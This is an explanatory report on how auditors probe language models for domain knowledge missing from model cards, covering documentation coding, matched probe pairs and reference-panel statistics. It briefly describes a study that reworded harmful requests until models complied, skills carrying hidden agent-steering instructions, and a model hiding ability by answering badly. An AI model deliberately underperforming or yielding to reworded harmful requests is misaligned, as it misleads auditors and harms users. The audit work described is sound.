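# Probing language models for domain knowledge their documentation omits: methods, baselines and false positives

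## What does it mean for a model to know more than its documentation says?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. Developers usually publish a document with each model that describes its purpose, test results and known limits. These documents are selective, and a model may be much better at medicine, law or programming than a reader would expect from them. An undeclared capability is an ability that a model shows in tests and that its documentation neither states nor implies. Auditors, who examine a model on behalf of someone other than its developer, can search for undeclared capabilities by giving the model questions or tasks, called probes, and scoring its answers. Researchers in this field use "know" to describe how often a model's answers are right, whether or not the model understands them.

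### Training, documents and access

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it on billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, to produce a base model with broad general information. Developers then fine-tune this model on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to improve it in one domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, also distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An auditor has to distinguish the two because a system can look up a fact that the model inside it never learned. The firm that sells a chatbot may also have built it on another firm's model, and may know little about how that model was developed.

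The usual document is the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed as a short account of a model's intended uses and its measured performance under various conditions. Developers of the most capable models often publish longer system cards, which also cover safety testing and safeguards. Outsiders can check some of what these documents contain. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies which of developers' published safety claims auditors can test by questioning the model. If a capability is undeclared, auditors have no claim to start from and must guess which domains to ask about.

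Most outsiders have only black-box access to a model, meaning they can ask it questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with white-box access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numerical values that training adjusts), and with outside-the-box access to the developer's methods, training data and internal test results. They conclude that black-box access allows substantially less scrutiny than the other two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but argues that auditors need at least this much because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit. Probing for undeclared knowledge needs only black-box access, which makes it easy to carry out but limits what a result can show.

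### Recall, task ability and training history

A high score on a set of medical questions may mean that a model recalls medical facts, or that it can do medical work, such as changing a treatment recommendation when a guideline changes. It may also mean that the developer deliberately trained the model on medical data, but the score is weak evidence of that.

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) examined how models learn clinical jargon. They wrote 100 questions about the meaning of jargon from real discharge notes and put them to several models whose pretraining text is public. OLMo Instruct 7B answered 54% correctly, although its developers had used no medical dataset in fine-tuning. Among the LLaMA models, which share a web corpus, accuracy rose from 54% for the smallest to 71% for the largest. Accuracy was also higher for jargon that appeared more often in the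 pretraining text. The researchers estimate that about 111,000 documents in OLMo's corpus used "AFIB" for atrial fibrillation, and only 12 used "AVSS" for "afebrile, vital signs stable". AVSS occurs more than 10,000 times in the hospital notes. Any model pretrained on enough of the web should therefore recall a fair amount of medical knowledge, and a larger model will probably recall more.

Medical training also does not reliably produce the highest scores. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training, specialised medical models scored lower than general-purpose ones. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training. Still, an auditor who treated the top scores as a sign of medical training would have misidentified which models were medically trained.

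Chess provides an example from outside medicine. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing English text, and users quickly discovered that it played chess at roughly the level of skilled human players. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) ran it through a few thousand moves without an illegal one. Carlini could only speculate that it played well because people mostly post good games online, so predicting the next move in a game record tends to yield a good move. GPT-4 could not get through a game against Carlini without illegal moves, even though it is the model documented as having trained on good chess. OpenAI researchers disclosed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that its pretraining data included chess games, and only those of players rated 1800 or higher. They disclosed this only for GPT-4, and OpenAI may well have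 used similar data for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4 might also have played better if users had presented the positions differently.

Sometimes the developer reports that it did no targeted training. Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" for the model's computer-security skills and that they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

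A score also cannot, in principle, establish a model's training history. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, consider a publisher who wants to prove that a developer trained a model on the publisher's articles. The publisher must show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left those articles out. That requires a comparison with the same model trained without them, and no such model exists. Outsiders do not know the full training set, and retraining a large model would cost too much even if they did. The publisher therefore cannot estimate the test's false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues accept other kinds of proof, such as random strings or watermarks planted in the text before publication, or long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

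Their argument concerns particular texts, but it also applies to whole domains. It may be stronger there, because almost every model pretrained on the web has seen some medical text. Comparing a model with other models is a rough substitute for comparing it with an otherwise identical model that never saw the domain. The comparison can show that a model is unusual, but not how it became so. Questions about training history need a different kind of test. For example, in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) inferred a fine-tuned model's training domain from its answers to prompts unrelated to that domain.

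A model may also recall a fact but fail to use it fully in a task. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. A separate model then graded whether each answer recognised the change and whether it fully applied it. An answer could recognise the change but still, for example, leave out a condition on which patients should get a treatment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, recognised 98.0% of the revisions and fully applied 77.9%. MedGemma 27B, a model specialised for medicine, recognised 94.1% and fully applied 60.4%. Forgetting cannot explain the gap, because the models were given the new evidence in the prompt.

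Similarly, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), both general and specialised models did worse in simulated conversations with patients than on multiple-choice questions. The kind of training data also seems to matter. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) found that training on textbook-style data brought limited gains on clinical tasks, while training on clinical cases worked well on those tasks and stayed competitive on tests of knowledge. A model may therefore be poor at medical work even if its developer deliberately trained it on medicine.

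### Omission and concealment

Finding an undeclared capability does not tell an auditor why the developer left it out. The most mundane explanation is that nobody tested for it. Capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and a developer who sells a model for customer service has no particular reason to test it on pharmacology. Habit also plays a part. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. All but two had a card, and the amount of safety and governance information in a card followed the developer's usual style, while the model's popularity predicted almost none of it. These figures do not cover domain knowledge, but they suggest that a thin card is weak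 evidence that the developer wanted to hide something.

The developer may not know about the undocumented knowledge either. Many developers train models partly on text that other models generated, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. Chae and colleagues call the result a hidden heritage. A small firm's model could acquire medical knowledge this way from a larger firm's model, even if the small firm never handled a medical dataset.

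A developer may also think the ability too obvious to mention. Almost every general-purpose model can answer medical questions, and its developer may see no more need to list medicine than geography. Many developers do mention medicine, but in a warning. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models come with statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, although the public increasingly does. Such a warning arguably implies that the model has the ability, which would mean the ability is not undeclared.

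Some developers have reasons to keep quiet. Training methods are trade secrets, and a frank description of the data could help competitors. Regulation is another reason. Under guidance from the British medicines regulator, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (MHRA, 2023), a general-purpose model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no claim of medical use, but such a claim probably makes it one and brings legal duties. A developer can therefore probably avoid those duties by saying nothing about medicine, even if the model is good at it. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that two popular models, neither authorised as a device, readily gave the kind of decision support that a regulated device would give.

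It seems reasonable to reserve the word concealment for cases in which the developer knew of the ability and left it out so that readers would not learn of it. Evidence of that would have to come from internal test results, training records or correspondence. The model's answers look the same whether the developer was careless or cunning. (A model can also hide an ability by answering badly, which is a separate problem.)

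### The procedure in outline

No single published protocol appears to cover the whole search for undeclared knowledge, though its parts have precedents. The following case and its numbers are hypothetical.

An online retailer buys a customer-service model. The vendor's model card covers orders, refunds and deliveries but doesn't mention medicine. An employee notices that the model gives detailed and correct answers when customers ask whether they can take two medicines together, and the retailer hires an auditor to find out whether this is unusual.

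The auditor first reads the model card, and the base model's card if the vendor has named the base model, and lists every domain they state or imply. If the vendor had advertised the model to pharmacies, that would imply knowledge of drug interactions, and the auditor would not count that knowledge as undocumented.

Next the auditor writes probe pairs, each made up of a specialist item and a control item that match in format, length and general difficulty, so that the difference in performance between them isolates domain knowledge. One specialist item might be "Which of these four medicines most increases the risk of bleeding in a patient on warfarin?" Its control might be "Which of these four rivers joins the Danube downstream of the city of Vienna?" The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* describes models trained on medical text that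 did well on common drug interactions and failed on rare ones. The auditor therefore includes interactions ranging from famous to obscure, because nearly every model would do well on a set of only famous ones and fail a set of only obscure ones.

The retailer's model is the suspect model, a term that implies no wrongdoing. It gets 84% of the specialist items right and 70% of the controls. The difference, 14 percentage points, is its pair gap. This gap alone means little, because the drug questions may be easier than the river questions. The auditor therefore gives the same pairs to a reference panel of, say, ten other models of similar size and age. Their average pair gap is −6 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The suspect model's gap is 20 points above that average. This is four standard deviations, so its z-score is 4.

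The controls also help the auditor avoid mistaking general ability for specialised medical knowledge. A large general-purpose model might get 90% of the drug questions right, more than the suspect model, and 96% of the controls. Its pair gap would be −6, the same as the panel's average, so the auditor would conclude that it is a strong model with no special leaning towards medicine.

A z-score beyond a threshold that the auditor chose in advance is a flag. The auditor follows up before concluding that the documentation omits anything, because the flag may be a false positive, meaning that the model has no unusual knowledge of the domain. The auditor writes new pairs in different words to see whether the result holds, and checks whether the chatbot consults a drug database, in which case the knowledge is in the surrounding software. To test task ability, the auditor might play a customer who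 mentions a third medicine halfway through the conversation. It makes sense to ask the vendor for outside-the-box information only after these checks. The vendor may answer that it fine-tuned the model on a pharmacy chain's chat records, or that it has no explanation.

### Who would want such a test

The retailer in this example cares mostly about task ability, because its customers may act on the answers. It could block medical questions, pass them to a pharmacist, or ask the vendor to test the ability properly and take responsibility for it. A disclaimer would probably not be enough. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, reports that the MHRA considers general disclaimers such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate and expects manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse. That guidance covers software that takes notes in consultations,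 but much the same concern applies to a shop's chatbot.

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face is more interested in where its models come from than in any one conversation. It could run the same probe pairs on many uploaded models and ask the developers of flagged ones to complete their cards, including the upstream models and generated data that Chae and colleagues want a standard card to list. Removing a model because of a flag alone would be hard to justify, since a flag can have many innocent explanations.

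The developer's purpose and the model's training history both matter a good deal to a regulator. The MHRA guidance treats a model as a likely medical device if someone developed, adapted or modified it for medical purposes, and a z-score cannot establish that. A flag could still show the regulator whose training records to request. It could also show where a product has strayed from its stated purpose, since a manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output, as the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* observes. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* says that a change in the model alone can significantly shift a product's behaviour, so a regulator would want the test repeated whenever the vendor changes the model.

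## What do model documents declare, and what do they leave out?

An auditor has to settle what a document declares before calling a capability undeclared. Two careful readers may disagree about whether "suitable for professional use" covers law, and an auditor who decides this after seeing the test results will be tempted to pick the reading that makes the results more interesting. It is safer to list the domains, define where each one ends (for example, whether medicine includes nutrition), and code the document against that list before running any probes.

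### Coding a document

The auditor codes each domain as declared, excluded or not mentioned, and copies out the passage that justifies the code. These codes are a working convention, not a published standard. A domain is declared if the document states or implies that the model is capable in it, for example through a benchmark score, an intended use, a description of the training data or the model's name. A domain is excluded if the document warns users away from it or describes the model as weak there. Any other domain is coded as not mentioned.

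Some exclusions in model documents restrict what people may do with the model, such as "not intended for medical advice", while others make claims about its ability, such as "performs poorly on medical questions". A high score on medical questions contradicts the claim about ability but is compatible with the restriction on use.

The phrase "general-purpose" is harder to interpret. It seems best to treat it as declaring about as much competence in every domain as similar models have, so an unusual strength in one domain still needs its own mention. Most readers probably understand the phrase much as the EU's AI Act does. Its definition, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". If the phrase declared every capability in every domain, almost no large model could have an undeclared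 one, but if it declared none, almost every large model would have dozens, since ordinary web pretraining gives a model some knowledge of medicine, law and programming.

Suppose a hypothetical model card reads: "A general-purpose assistant. Solves 62% of the problems on a public Python benchmark. Not for use in giving legal advice." The auditor might code it like this:

| Domain | Relevant passage | Code | What a test could contradict |
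|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | "Solves 62% of the problems" | Declared | The score, if the model solves far fewer of the same problems |
| Law | "Not for use in giving legal advice" | Excluded (use only) | Nothing, because the passage is about permission |
| Medicine | Only "general-purpose" | Not mentioned | The implied ordinary level, if the model is far stronger than similar models |

Only medicine could count as an undeclared capability here. If the model were also unusually good at law, the auditor could report that separately, because the warning shows that the developer had at least considered legal questions.

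### Turning statements into tests

Researchers at Oregon State University developed a stricter version of this step for safety claims. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, they used software to extract 178 candidate statements about self-harm, violent content and bias from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three of the researchers then applied written rules in a fixed order, settled disagreements by majority vote, and kept 56 claims. The rules keep statements that the model has some property or behaves in some way. They discard plans for the future, example prompts, descriptions of how an evaluation works, and advice on how people should use the model.

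The researchers judged 29 of the 56 claims testable, meaning that someone could write a prompt whose answer would count for or against the claim. Eighteen of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot reproduce, and six concerned a single component, such as a filter, apart from the rest of the system. No prompt could objectively settle the last three. In the Claude card, 20 of 31 claims were testable, compared with 9 of 25 in the GPT-5.5 card.

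An auditor looking for undeclared knowledge could use most of these rules but should keep any advice on how the model should be used. A sentence such as "do not use for diagnosis" doesn't describe the model's behaviour, but it may be the only mention of medicine in a model card.

To test the claims, the researchers picked 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and decided which were relevant to each claim. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had even one relevant request. The researchers also had to decide whether refusal was the right outcome for each claim. If a card admits that a model will occasionally comply with extreme misuse, for example, a case of compliance doesn't contradict the card. Refusal was a meaningful test for 11 claims, nine of which had a relevant request.

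Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then used software to reword the requests by swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, or changing the social group named in a request. Across 1,836 reworded requests, automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with the new version. The researchers read these cases and confirmed only 19, which were still enough to contradict six of the nine claims.

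In about half of the 312 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model had done nothing wrong by answering. Faulty rewordings were concentrated among the flagged cases, where only 28% of the reworded requests preserved the original intent, compared with 89% in a sample of 150 reworded requests. Probes for domain knowledge probably have the same problem, so an auditor should reread the items that contribute most to a surprising result, even if a random sample of the items looked fine.

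Deciding what would contradict a claim also proved harder than recognising one. The three researchers' agreement was 0.91 when identifying claims and 0.46 when judging whether refusal was the right test, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For example, Anthropic's card reported that on a bias benchmark Claude abstains too often but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers got the model to list ethnic slurs and counted this as a contradiction, but Anthropic could fairly reply that the sentence was about the benchmark's questions. An auditor can avoid some of these disputes by writing next to each code, in advance, what result would contradict it.

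Where the researchers found no counterexample, they recorded "no counterexample observed" and did not call the claim verified.

### Declared and actual capabilities

The comparison between documents and behaviour has a neat formal version for agent skills. These are add-on packages that let an AI agent do things such as read files, use passwords or send data over a network. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, start from a fixed list of 29 capabilities. For each skill *s* they define *D*(*s*) as the set of capabilities that its description declares and *A*(*s*) as the set that its code and instructions actually contain. They then take the difference in each direction:

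- *U*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) \ *D*(*s*), the capabilities that are present but undeclared
- *O*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) \ *A*(*s*), the capabilities that are declared but absent

Suppose a skill's description lists sending messages and reading a calendar, but its code sends messages and reads passwords. Then *U* contains reading passwords, and *O* contains reading a calendar.

The fixed list makes the two sides comparable. Without it, someone has to judge each time whether "syncs your account" covers reading a password. A list of domains likewise lets us compare a language model's documentation with its knowledge.

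The other half of the method, working out *A*(*s*), is harder to apply to language models. Wu and colleagues could analyse the package itself, using conventional program analysis for most of the code and a language model for the text. A language model's weights contain no comparable list of what it knows. Its knowledge of a domain is also a matter of degree, and if any medical knowledge put medicine into *A*, medicine would be there for nearly every model. For domain knowledge, it makes more sense to let *A* contain the domains in which a model is unusually strong compared with a reference panel. *U* is then what remains after the auditor removes the declared domains and sets aside the excluded ones. This makes *A* depend on which models are in the panel, whereas checking a skill for code that reads passwords requires no comparison with other skills.

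Wu and colleagues applied their method to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw, a public registry. They found at least one mismatch in 80% of the skills, or 91% when they included mismatches that fitted none of their categories. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. These shares cover both undeclared capabilities and capabilities that a description declared but the code lacked, and harmless errors were often of the second kind. If every hostile mismatch were an undeclared capability, about 31% of undeclared capabilities would be hostile. Nobody has checked the intent labels against human judgement, so the percentages based on them are rough.

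The hostile share also varied with what the description left out. It was 10% for file access, 56% for access to passwords and other credentials, and 96% for hidden instructions that steer the agent. Developers often forget to mention that a program reads files, because most programs do. Omitting medical knowledge from a general-purpose language model's documentation is probably more like omitting file access than hidden instructions.

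### How much the documents leave out

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, such as its datasets, licence and parent models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool filled in the inventory's field for the model's domain for only four models. It found datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 (0.2%) had one that went beyond placeholder text.

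The tool accounts for some of these gaps. It left the intended-use field empty in every inventory, although it is hard to believe that none of the nearly 98,000 model cards stated an intended use. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may have affected their results. The domain figure has a similar problem. The 269 models with the most complete inventories included versions of BioMistral and MedGemma, whose names alone point to medicine, yet at most four of the 269 can have had an entry for domain. The count therefore shows that machine-readable information about domains barely exists, but developers may still mention domains in their prose, so an auditor has to read the prose, the tags and the name.

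Documentation of training data could help indicate what a model knows, since a model that trained heavily on court judgments will probably know some law. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) used 24 yes-or-no criteria to examine what developers disclosed about pretraining for 41 releases from 17 model families. Developers described the stages of training for all 41 releases and gave the amount of data for 37, but they reported each domain's share of the data for only three. None of those three was among the 27 open-weight releases, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and code remain largely unavailable.

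Meta's report on Llama 3.1 came fairly close to meeting the criterion. It divides the training data into 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Islam and Zaman judged these categories too broad. An auditor can use them to mark programming as declared, but medicine and law are presumably included in general knowledge and not listed separately.

Disclosure also does not steadily improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases and found that the later one met fewer criteria in 11 cases, more in six and the same number in seven. They counted an earlier release's description towards a later one only when the developer had stated that it still applied. That rule suits a study of disclosure, but an auditor searching for undeclared capabilities should perhaps be more lenient, because a reader who saw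 medicine mentioned in the previous version's card has some reason to expect it in the new version.

The largest developers disclose more about capabilities than about data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 reflects stricter scoring, as the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

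Companies usually published evaluations of what their models can do, but training data was among the topics they disclosed least. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This weakens the evidence for even a declared capability, since a model may have scored well on a legal benchmark partly because it had seen the questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, which makes it harder for an auditor to find reference models of similar size.

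### Which version the document describes

Even a thorough document may describe a different version of the model from the one an auditor queries. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its results came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now serving requests is the one that was evaluated.

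A company can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An auditor who coded a document from the start of that period and ran the probes at the end would be comparing a description of one model with the behaviour of another, and might mistake a new ability for one the document had omitted. Auditors can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version where the company offers one and recording the date of every test. The risk is harder to reduce with consumer chatbots, because none of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

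The company that hosts a model can also change the model's behaviour, for example by adding content filters or storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Of seven hosting services, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. Replicate, another of the seven, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later check that the version is identical to the one they tested. It is therefore technically possible to link documents to exact versions, but most companies have not done it.

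Probing may also breach a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies prohibited benchmarking outright or had broader clauses on competing products that could cover it. An auditor may need written permission before sending a few thousand questions to a commercial model.

### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well. *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, the kinds of system that can incorporate it, the acceptable use policy, and the type and origin of the training data.

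According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must also keep technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the documentation must contain, again starting with the model's intended tasks. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk profile. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, providers must add their evaluation methods and results, including how they looked for limitations.

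A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a standard form for recording this information. The legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Neither annex requires a provider to list the domains in which a model is strong. The general duty to explain capabilities might cover an unusual strength the provider knows about, but it would be harder to apply to one the provider never looked for.

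Much of this documentation is also not public. In the retailer's case, the vendor might have a file from the base model's developer that the retailer has never seen. An outside auditor can therefore code medicine as "not mentioned" when a document they can't see covers it at length, so it is better to word the finding as "not mentioned in the public documentation".

### Why silence is weak evidence

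A missing mention would be informative if developers reliably mentioned the domains in which their models are strong, but the surveys suggest that they don't. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are unusually strong in medicine, and that the model cards for 10 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950 mention medicine. Of the 980 cards that don't mention it, 40 belong to unusually strong models. Finding no mention would therefore lower an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model is unusually strong only from 5% to about 4%.

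So when a card doesn't mention medicine, an unusual strength there is only slightly less likely. A mention is far more informative in this example, because half of the 20 models whose cards mention medicine are unusually strong. An omission is also poor evidence that the developer concealed something, since 940 of the 980 models whose cards omit medicine have no unusual strength to conceal. If a domain is coded "not mentioned", a strong result there would be undeclared, but an auditor has almost no reason to expect one.

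An omission is also more informative when the rest of the document is thorough. Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations in 49% of the inventories that listed both a paper and a dataset, but in only 7% of those that listed neither. Developers who document one thing tend to document others. An auditor can allow for this by counting how many of the listed domains a document mentions. There is no reason to single out the absence of medicine in a card that covers one domain out of twelve, but if the card reports results for eleven and leaves out only medicine, the auditor could reasonably ask the developer why before running any probes.

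## How is a pair of probes built?

After an auditor has coded a model card and found, for example, that it doesn't mention medicine, they write the probe pairs. Each pair needs a medical question and a control that resembles it in everything except the medicine. Researchers have already worked out how to do most parts of this task for other purposes, and an auditor can reuse their methods.

### Where the matched control comes from

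The pair gap resembles a measure that *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced for activation probes. These are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, for example to predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb. A high score may mean that the activations contain grammatical information, or that the classifier has memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore trained the same classifier on a control task, in which each word had a random label that the classifier could learn only by memorising it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. One classifier scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A simpler one scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 26 points, so its high score on the real task was much better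 evidence that the activations contained grammatical information.

Hewitt and Liang's control measures how much a classifier can memorise, while an auditor's control measures how well a model answers questions in general. Subtracting either control score works only if the control excludes what is being measured. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on a control task with random labels, although other tests suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that a model's internal states contribute nothing to the control score. Using vitamin questions as controls for medicine would be a similar mistake, since medical training would improve both scores and shrink the gap.

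Using more than one kind of control can help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two for the same classifier, each ruling out a different shortcut. An auditor could match some medical items with controls from everyday subjects and others with controls from physics or geology. If the gap between the medical items and their controls is large for the everyday subjects but disappears for the scientific ones, the model is probably strong in science generally.

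### Choosing subfields and writing specialist items

A domain like medicine is too broad to sample without a plan. Suppose a model scores 30 points higher than its peers on drug interactions and the same as them elsewhere. If one medical item in ten concerns drug interactions, the model's advantage across the whole set is only 3 points. The auditor should divide the domain into subfields, write enough items for each one, and report each gap separately.

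Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, did this for mathematics. They had a language model divide the subject into 10 areas and 78 narrower capabilities, then write roughly 109 tasks for each capability. The two strongest models they compared were close overall, but o3-mini did slightly better in geometry and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in linear algebra.

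Common benchmarks are a poor guide to subfields. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used a tool to break a model's activations into thousands of labelled concepts, then checked which ones appeared in ten benchmarks. It found 314 concepts entirely missing, including legal ones, while English football was among the best covered. This method requires access to a model's internals. An auditor with only black-box access could instead take the subfields from a professional syllabus or a textbook's table of contents.

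The items in each subfield should range from familiar to obscure. Obscure topics seem to yield more usable questions than common facts. In *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, they yielded 1.71 to 3.45 times as many.

In multiple-choice items, the wrong options need as much care as the question. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, asked models to pick the definition of a medical term from five options. The wrong options were the four definitions of other terms closest in meaning to the right one, excluding any so close that they might also be correct. They also spread the right answers evenly across the five letters. An auditor should select wrong options for the controls in the same way, because implausible ones would make the controls too easy.

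### Matching the control

Format and length are the easiest features to match. Both items should have the same number of options, similar sentence structures and roughly the same number of words. Reading difficulty is harder to match, because technical terms are often long and rare, but the auditor can keep the rest of the wording equally plain.

A recall question needs another recall question as its control, because step-by-step reasoning can affect scores on recall questions differently from scores on questions that take several steps to solve. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares the scores of several models when they answer immediately and when they first reason step by step. For Qwen 3B, a small model, reasoning raised the score in elementary mathematics from 43% to 77% but lowered the score in clinical knowledge from 61% to 56%. If the clinical questions were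 the specialist items and the mathematics questions the controls, the pair gap would be +18 points without reasoning and −21 with it, even though the model's medical knowledge would be the same.

The most thorough example of matching comes from arithmetic. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wanted new problems as hard as those in GSM8k, a public benchmark. They asked people to write problems with a set number of calculation steps, and had others solve each one without seeing the intended answer. They then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

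Three checks tested how well the new problems matched the old ones from GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

An auditor can adapt the odd-one-out test by replacing the technical terms with invented words, since otherwise the topic would give the medical item away. The timed test is harder to adapt, because most people can't answer specialist questions at any speed. The two halves don't have to be equally hard, because the comparison with the reference panel accounts for any difference that affects every model alike. A mismatch is serious when it affects some models more than others, as a mismatch in reasoning steps does.

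*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) sets a stricter standard, accepting a new version of an old benchmark only if four statistical tests all fail to distinguish it from the original. The two probes in a pair differ in topic on purpose, so this standard would be too strict for the probes as a whole, but an auditor could run similar tests on features such as length. With only a few dozen items, these tests may miss a real difference.

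### Three worked pairs

The pairs below are illustrations written for this purpose.

| Domain | Specialist item | Control item |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient takes lithium every day. Which of these four drugs is most likely to raise the level of lithium in the blood? (A) theophylline; (B) acetazolamide; (C) indapamide; (D) mannitol. Answer: C | A gardener grows pink hydrangeas every year. Which of these four soil additives is most likely to turn the flowers blue next summer? (A) ground limestone; (B) hardwood ash; (C) aluminium sulphate; (D) steamed bone meal. Answer: C |
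| Law | Under English contract law, a buyer accepts a seller's offer by letter, and replying by post is reasonable. At what moment is the contract normally formed? (A) when the buyer writes the letter; (B) when the buyer posts it; (C) when it reaches the seller; (D) when the seller reads it. Answer: B | Under the laws of football, a player receives a pass near the opponents' goal. At what moment does the referee judge the player's position for offside? (A) when the teammate gets the ball; (B) when the teammate plays it; (C) when it reaches the player; (D) when the player shoots. Answer: B |
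| Code | In Python 3, the function `add(x, items=[])` appends `x` to `items` and returns `items`. A program calls `add(1)` and then `add(2)`. What does the second call return? (A) `[2]`; (B) `[1, 2]`; (C) `[2, 1]`; (D) `[1]`. Answer: B | In tennis, the server wins the first point of a game and then wins the second. What score does the umpire call after the second point? (A) 15–love; (B) 30–love; (C) 20–love; (D) 40–love. Answer: B |

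In the medical pair, the three wrong drugs tend to lower lithium levels, and the three wrong additives tend to keep hydrangeas pink, so a model can't eliminate any of them just by knowing which substances are related to lithium or soil. Both items in the legal pair are about when a rule applies, and in both the intuitive answer, the moment of arrival, is wrong. The legal item also specifies the jurisdiction, because the answer may differ elsewhere.

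Both items in the programming pair require one odd rule and two events in sequence. Python creates the default list once and reuses it, so the second call adds to the list the first call left. The items differ in notation, since nothing in tennis looks like `items=[]`. A model might fail the specialist item because it can't read the notation, although reading it is arguably part of knowing how to program.

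### What the control removes

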